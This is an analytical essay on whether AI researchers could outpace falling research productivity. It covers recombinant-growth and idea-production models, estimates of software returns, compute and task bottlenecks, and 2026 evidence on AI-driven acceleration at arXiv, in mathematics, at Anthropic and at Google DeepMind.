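Growing knowledge also creates opportunities, because people can combine old ideas into new ones. Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) modelled invention on plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to create new ones, which they can then cross again.

A plant-breeding station with 100 varieties can make 4,950 pairs. If it can test 5,000 crosses a year, it can test them all within a year. With 10,000 varieties, it has about 50 million pairs, which would take about 10,000 years to test. The more varieties the station produces, the smaller the share of possible crosses it can test. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of ideas.

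Charles Jones combined Weitzman's model with Kortum's. He treats an invention as a recipe that may include or omit each of N known ingredients, which makes 2^N possible recipes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so ten ingredients allow about a thousand and 20 allow about a million. If the pool has a thin tail, each doubling of the number of draws adds the same absolute amount to the best technique, so each new ingredient does too. If the number of ingredients that researchers have examined grows by a steady percentage, technology also grows by a steady percentage, even without a Pareto tail.

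This is a strong reply to the fear that ideas will run out, and patent data give it some support. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, which found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

But the model still needs a growing research force to keep the number of ingredients examined growing steadily. Good recipes become rarer, and the rapid growth in possible recipes offsets this only while people keep working through them. If the research force stopped growing, percentage growth would fade in this model too.

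Researchers might also be unable to keep up. When they add one ingredient to a list of 20, they have to evaluate a million new recipes, as many as the first 20 ingredients allowed. Jones answers that most combinations are obviously bad. He quotes the economist George Akerlof, who reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters likewise ignore nearly all possible lines of play and often find the best move. Experts in cooking and chess have a good sense of what will fail, so the answer is plausible in those fields. It is less plausible for drugs, because candidates that look excellent on paper often fail in patients.

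Jones also assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of the others'. Real recipes that share most of their ingredients tend to be similar, so a million variations on one cake may contain only a few surprises. He expects his result to hold if this similarity fades quickly as the ingredients change, but he leaves that question to later research. The result also depends on the shape of the tail. With the very thin tail of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, even this explosive increase in recipes produces only linear growth. A hard ceiling on quality would still stop progress, no matter how many recipes there were.

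### Which causes could AI remove?

Of the reasons discovery gets harder, the burden of knowledge is the easiest to imagine AI removing. Human experts take decades to train, and most of what they know is lost when they die. Developers can train an AI system once and copy it as often as they like, and one system can be competent in chemistry, statistics and patent law. Research would no longer depend on how much one person can learn in a lifetime.

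AI could also loosen the limit on processing ideas. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Recombinant Growth*, chemists, biologists and particle physicists have used AI in their discoveries for decades, and deep learning has given this work new momentum. At Weitzman's breeding station, a predictive program might narrow the 50 million crosses to a few thousand worth trying. AI would ease the thinking involved in processing ideas, but the breeders would still have to test those crosses by growing them.

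AI could easily make crowding worse. A million copies of one model, trained on the same papers, might have much the same ideas and duplicate each other's work more than a million people would. They could also produce far more papers than people could read, and Chu and Evans's results suggest that readers would then rely even more on famous ones. An organisation that controlled all the copies could reduce the waste by giving each a different problem, but competing companies would have less reason to coordinate.

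AI's effect on instruments and institutions is harder to predict. Better design and robotic construction might make apparatus cheaper, but building it would still require materials, energy and a site. AI could fill in scientists' forms, but it could equally help agencies demand more of them, and it would not by itself make a cautious regulator accept more risk.

Depletion is different because it concerns what is left to find. AI researchers could make discoveries much faster and choose more promising problems, but they could not replace the easy discoveries that people have already made. If the supply of discoveries is fixed, faster research would only use it up sooner.

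AI also cannot speed up every experiment. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: four for design and analysis, and six for waiting to see what happens to patients. If AI eliminated the first four years, development would still take six, and the pace would rise by two thirds. More laboratories could run more trials in parallel, and simulations might replace some trials, but one that has to show whether patients are still healthy after six years would still take six years.

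## Under what conditions could AI researchers outrun the decline?

In the standard models, research effort grows only because more people do research. But AI researchers are programs, so better software or more computers would mean more researchers, and advances in technology would themselves increase research effort. Discoveries would still get harder to make, but the number of researchers might grow fast enough to more than make up for it.

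Whether AI researchers could outrun the decline in research productivity depends largely on what AI can improve. If AI improves only software, and the stock of computers stays fixed, progress speeds up only when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If machines also do the physical work and build more machines, much lower returns are enough.

### Better software on the same computers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the mechanism with a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A computer runs one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computer to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months.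 Progress slows because the work triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles. If the work instead increases by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Progress then accelerates, even though each doubling takes more papers than the last.

The idea production function gives the general condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a given computer can do. If the number of computers doing research is fixed, research effort S is proportional to A. Replacing S with A in the equation

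growth of A = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

gives, with a different constant θ,

growth of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If the crowding exponent λ is larger than the difficulty exponent β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the power of A is positive and each advance raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, each advance lowers it. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows three examples in which the first doubling takes six months.

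| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 5.6 months | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 6.7 months | 9.1 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | about 4.3 times as long | 2.1 years | 169 years | about a million years |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about seven and a half years. Economists call this explosive growth, or a singularity. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall as programs approached the maximum possible efficiency. Many writers call a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

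The last row uses the values for the whole US economy. If AI software were as hard to improve as technology in general, AI researchers' progress would soon slow almost as much as that of a human research force that had stopped growing.

Returns (r) slightly below 1 would be much less reassuring to anyone who fears sudden change, because even a slowing process could bring a burst of invention before it fades. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take just under four years when r is 1.2 and a little over eight when r is 0.8.

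### Machines that build more machines

Now suppose that machines do all the work, in mines and factories as well as laboratories, and that their owners reinvest a fixed share of output in more machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, because there is no shortage of human workers to hold them back. Better technology also makes each machine more productive, so the number of machines, K, grows at a rate proportional to the level of technology:

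growth of K = s · A

The constant s depends on how much the owners reinvest. Here A stands for technology in general and not just for software. If a fixed share of the machines does research, effort is proportional to K, and

growth of A = θ · A^(−β) · K^λ

Even if technology stood still, the machines would keep multiplying at a steady percentage rate. K^λ would therefore grow without limit while A^(−β) stayed the same, and sooner or later research would move technology forward again. Each advance would then make the machines multiply faster, which would speed up research further. The economy settles into a pattern in which

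growth of A = s · λ/(1+β) · A

Technology's growth rate is now proportional to its level, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whatever the value of β.

Suppose the stock of machines grows by 10% a year at first, and that λ is 1 and β is 3.1, as in the bottom row of the table. In the settled pattern, technology initially grows at about 2.4% a year. Its level doubles after about 20 years, again after another ten, and again after another five. A higher β would slow the start but could not prevent the acceleration. Falling research productivity alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

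According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2019 paper that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but emphasized that bottlenecks might prevent this. In a review, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

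The argument assumes that machines never run short of land, energy or minerals. An appendix by Erdil and colleagues gives a more general condition. If output rises with the number of machines to the power α, growth explodes when

r + α > 1

With unlimited resources α is 1, so any positive r is enough. If land or minerals are so scarce that doubling the machines less than doubles output, α is below 1. For the US economy r is about one third, so α would have to be above about two thirds. An explosion could therefore continue under moderate scarcity but not severe scarcity, and scarcity would eventually become severe on a finite planet.

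Most realistic cases lie between a fixed stock of computing hardware and a fully automated economy. AI might design better chips or help to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are researchers' judgements, not measurements.

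Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how progress in one field helps research in others and how higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and still get a singularity within six years. If those trends continue and the model is right, a singularity may not require anything close to full automation outside software.

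### How high are the returns to software research?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This shortcut works best when both have grown steadily for a long time, and can be far off otherwise. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteers keep detailed records. They measured progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests volunteers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to the records, they got 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1, although their margin of error includes 1.

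For four other kinds of software, the only data available were an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing on the subject. The estimates of r came from Bayesian methods with a very broad range of starting values. The median of that range was 1, so an estimate near 1 from so little data may depend heavily on the starting assumption.

The table compares these results with more recent ones. The ranges cover 90% or 95% of the probability, except for Forethought's, which are judgements.

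| Source | What it measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
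| Forethought | AI software, with computing power growing | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software, with computing power fixed | – | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Eth and Davidson started with the 2024 estimates and adjusted them upward for two reasons. Better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, such as giving it tools, and software research also produces new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. They thought each might double r. They then lowered their range because past software progress took place while computing power was growing fast, and researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. If computing power were fixed, there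 would be no new scales to explore.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, gives separate estimates. Its figures in the table measure effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, which gives an r slightly below 1.

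The most recent estimate, in Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on how much computing it takes to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of computers can support. Most earlier studies measured how much computing it takes to train one. The efficiency of running models grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The result is barely above the threshold, and estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten between sources. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

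Many of the central estimates are a little above 1, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies share data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's study draw heavily on the 2024 estimates. All the studies also use periods when people did nearly all the research to infer what AI researchers would achieve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence as inconclusive but considers explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for. That seems right, since the estimates leave open whether r is above 1 for AI software but show that the economy-wide figure of one third is a poor guide to it.

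### Computing power for experiments

AI companies need computers both to run AI researchers and to test the researchers' ideas. Better software lets companies run more AI researchers on the same computers. If experiments are essential, the growing number of researchers could end up waiting for computer time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that when research needs both thought and computing power, the threshold depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

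| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion on fixed hardware requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (thought replaces computing power easily) | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by thought's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 (thought replaces it poorly) | β below 0 |

With β below 0, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, because discovery would keep getting easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. The condition is also demanding if the elasticity is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing power. If thought accounts for only the remaining third, r would have to be above 3, and all their central estimates fall short. Their estimate of r for language models, for example, is 1.89, which drops to about 0.63 when multiplied by that third.

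An elasticity below 1 limits how much AI researchers can speed up progress, but the limit can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. If thought and computing power start with equal weights, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2^5, or about 30, so a year's progress would take about 12 days.

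Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. This test gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that there is no serious bottleneck.

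But the largest AI models also grew much larger, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. The elasticity comes out at about zero, so extra thought doesn't help without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They point out that this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which could badly distort the second result.

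In the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepted a commenter's argument that the ratio of researchers to computing power at AI companies has already changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of one should have nearly halted progress by now, and it hasn't. Davidson added that the argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

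Eth and Davidson also give several reasons why AI researchers might manage with the computers they have. More efficient software lets them run experiments with less computing power. If a laptop could train a model as capable as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could experiment on models that capable. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on problems that need little computing.

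Experiments that need less computing power help only if companies don't use the efficiency gains to make their best models larger. If a gain lets a company train a model ten times as powerful on the same computers, an experiment at the new frontier takes as many computers as before. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments remain a reliable guide to large models. Some clearly have been reliable, but nobody knows whether that would hold through many doublings.

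Training time may also limit progress, because a new model can take months to train however many researchers are waiting to use it. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and the model's effective size ten times as large. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

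Some discoveries also have to come in order, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. The idea production function omits this constraint, so, as Ho and Whitfill observe, it implies that an infinite number of researchers would improve software infinitely within minutes. The crowding exponent λ accounts for duplicated work but not for time spent waiting for results. This problem, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses, makes the shortest doubling times in any simple model hard to believe.

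### Tasks that resist automation

Research also involves many tasks, and AI may do some of them far better than others. A system that analyses data instantly is of limited use if people still have to choose the question, obtain permission for the study and repair the equipment. Economists call such tasks weak links because the worst-performing ones limit the progress of the whole project.

Speeding up some research tasks helps only up to a point if others remain slow, just as designing a drug faster doesn't shorten a six-year trial. People freed from automated tasks could help with the rest, which would raise the limit but not remove it. In the model used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold when it can do nine tenths.

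Jones and Tonetti studied weak links in the US economy as a whole. They estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. For each task, machines' productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster than workers', but machines raised output mainly because businesses kept giving them new tasks.

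They then simulated a future in which automation produces more ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that people still have to decide which matrix to invert even though computers can do the inversion extremely fast.

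These forecasts are probably more reliable about the mechanism than about the dates. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines took over each year. Their forecasts also depend heavily on the speed of automation, as the difference between their two scenarios shows, and past decades may be a poor guide to that speed.

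In reply to the weak-links argument, Tadepalli argues that progress can keep accelerating even if AI doesn't automate every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it shrinks, Tadepalli uses the evaluation group METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI models can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes skilled people. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Given how task lengths vary in METR's collection, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. If people still had to do 10% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 4%.

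Less than half of this progress came from better software. The rest came from more computing power, which might not increase during a software explosion. Tadepalli allows for this and calculates a separate measure of returns for automation, which, like r, must be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. In 80% of simulations, software efficiency limits progress more than the tasks left to people do. Both measures are above 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

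The reply works best for tasks that are hard because they are long. METR's collection has 96 software and research tasks with known completion times, and Tadepalli assumes that a model able to do a task of one length can do every shorter one. But choosing a promising question may take an expert only five minutes and still be hard to automate. Other tasks may stay with people because the law requires it or because they involve waiting for a crop to grow. If the set of essential tasks left to people stopped shrinking, even at a small size, the weak-links argument would apply in full.

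### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites falling research productivity in one of several arguments against a singularity. If good ideas get harder to find, each improvement in AI should take more work than the last, so we should not expect AI systems to keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

Computer chips show that declining research productivity isn't enough to rule out accelerating progress. Research on chips became far less productive, but chips improved so quickly that r was about 5. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, each doubling would have taken about 43% less time than the one before, even though each researcher's percentage contribution kept falling. A decline in research productivity shows at most that β is above zero. To rule out an explosion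 on fixed hardware, β would have to be at least as large as λ. If machines can build more machines without limit, no value of β is large enough to rule out an explosion.

Thorstad's argument is stronger against the idea that AI researchers would speed up every technology at once. With returns of about one third for the economy as a whole, better technology alone would not boost research enough to offset the rising difficulty of further advances, so the research force would have to keep growing in some other way. His argument also casts doubt on the optimistic estimates for AI software, most of which are close enough to 1 that a modest error could put the true value below it. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall below 1 even for AI software, because a fixed set of computers can only do so much. They see no reason why that limit should be close to the abilities of the first AI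 researchers, but nobody has measured how far away it is.

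## What has AI done to the pace of research so far?

The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. By late 2026, scientists and programmers had worked with capable AI long enough to provide some direct evidence of its effect on research. Much of this evidence is easy to misread, because researchers can write more without getting more results, and can get more results without technology improving any faster. A drug company that adopts AI might produce twice as many reports and increase the number of promising molecules it finds by a third, yet bring no more medicines to market.

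Papers and lines of code are much easier to count than improvements in technology, so a good deal of the evidence is about them.

### Papers and code

The preprint server arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and from 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

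The cap affects only people who would have posted three or more papers in a month. Since the total rose anyway, most of the growth probably came from people who post less often than that, although some prolific authors may have asked their co-authors to submit for them.

A doubling of papers doesn't show that twice as many contain something new, and the moderators' complaint suggests that they don't. AI makes it quicker to write up a study and to split one study into three papers. More papers could even slow a field down, if Chu and Evans are right that readers in crowded fields turn to work that is already famous.

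Studies of programmers go a little further, because they can check what happened to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is fair evidence against the worry that AI merely adds faulty code. However, developers under orders to double their output can raise the count by splitting one change into two. A pointless change may also stay in the code if it causes no trouble, so the reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the extra changes were worth making.

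According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding does little for any of these tasks. The figures for downloads resemble those for patents, where a company can invent more without the economy growing faster.

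AI companies have seen larger increases. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done, given that coding is only part of the job. In every model Kwa considered, coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. Kwa notes that colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

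### Solved problems in mathematics

Counting results works better in mathematics, because a proof is either correct or not. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In the same month OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about the shortest routes along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. Sophie Huiberts describes the conjecture in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

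People did little of the inventive work in some of these cases. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

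Mathematicians are therefore getting more major results for each hour of their own work. That higher rate may not last. Suppose a field has 500 open problems and its members solve ten a year. An AI system arrives that can solve 200 of them, and it does so in two years. If the system doesn't improve, it can then solve only newly posed problems. If people pose 20 a year and it can solve eight of them, its rate drops from 100 a year to eight. Measurements taken during those two years would show a tenfold rise in productivity, but most of it would come from clearing a backlog.

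The famous results of 2026 seem to come at least partly from a backlog of problems posed long before. But the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so they weren't merely neglected. If AI keeps improving, each advance will bring more problems within reach and the burst of results will continue. The rate of discovery in mathematics would then depend more on progress in AI research than on anything in mathematics.

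Recent problems could distinguish the two cases. If AI solves a question posed in 2027 as quickly as it solved the old ones, the higher rate comes not just from clearing a backlog. Another test is whether the number of problems solved per year stays high once the well-known lists run out. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate, but their study predates the Riemann and Hirsch results by three months.

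A count of proofs also leaves out their cost. If a researcher earns $100,000 a year, $100 million of computing counts as 1,000 effective researchers working for a year. A proof that needed that much computing might represent lower research productivity than one by a professor working alone, even if it arrived much sooner.

Solved problems also differ in how much they add to knowledge. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof of the hypothesis established them all at once. This would look like a huge advance in a count of theorems, but most experts had already expected the hypothesis to be true and had worked on that basis.

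In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. For example, attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem led nineteenth-century mathematicians to much of modern algebraic number theory long before anyone had a proof. If an AI system had produced a proof in 1840 that nobody could learn from, it would have settled the problem, but the theory might have come much later.

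The objection matters for productivity because understanding makes the next discovery easier. It is weaker if people can extract the ideas from an AI's proof, as Khanna and colleagues did, or if AI systems can build on each other's proofs without humans understanding them. Either way, solving a problem in pure mathematics seldom changes what engineers can build in the next few years. The burst of 2026 is therefore evidence about AI's abilities and the number of results, but hardly any evidence yet about the growth of technology.

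### AI research at Anthropic

Outsiders have tried to measure AI's effect on the rate of improvement in only one field, AI research itself, and such measurements are scarce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data are mostly test scores, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and propose other measures for companies to track.

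The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including training records, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

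The next table gives the estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
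| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The range in the first row understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, and most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work.

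If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, part of the apparent acceleration may be a return to normal. The lower figure for all developers fits that reading, though METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace. The scores of the unreleased models make this argument much harder to maintain.

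AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People devised that technique, and a new technique can bring a burst of easy improvements, as personal computers once did for patents.

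METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is confident that computing power for training did not grow faster than before, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One employee, a researcher, told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

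Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers accelerate. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, so there is no particular reason to distrust them. But the published numbers alone are good evidence of some acceleration and considerably weaker evidence of a doubling.

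Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. Its safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI makes research about twice as fast. In August the company estimated the speedup at less than twofold, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

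### Faster progress with falling research productivity

A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if each accounted for half of past progress and only the methods now improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

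If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easy improvements sooner, so they would need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is ten times as much work per researcher as without AI.

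In informal polls where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure of about ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and somewhat different assumptions would have put Cotra's figure well above or below ten.

If AI's work counts as research effort, these numbers imply that research productivity has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, since ten times the labour yields twice the progress. Part of that fall comes from researchers waiting for experiments, and part from better methods getting harder to find.

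Progress per employee may have fallen too. If Anthropic's staff grew as fast as Tadepalli estimated for leading AI companies, it roughly tripled in the 16 months or so between the midpoints of METR's earlier and later periods. With twice the progress from three times the staff, progress per employee would have fallen by a third, compared with two thirds without any acceleration. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic may have grown faster or slower than average, but progress per employee would have risen only if the staff had less than doubled.

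By these figures, AI has increased research effort faster than discovery has become harder, but it has not made discovery easier. The computer-chip industry also increased its research effort for decades, by hiring more people, but its rate of progress stayed constant, whereas Anthropic's has apparently risen.

One year of faster progress doesn't show that returns to research effort (r) are above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. Any large addition to the research force raises growth for a while, even if r is well below 1. The test is whether progress keeps accelerating as each generation of models helps to build the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the following year, but the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes the details of the bottlenecks METR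 examined.

### Google DeepMind and a test of independent research

Google reached a different conclusion about its own laboratory a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and says that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

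On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which would include a programmer using an AI tool to find a bug. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Circumstances may have changed within the month, and a company has different reasons to play an effect up or down in a safety report than in an interview about new products.

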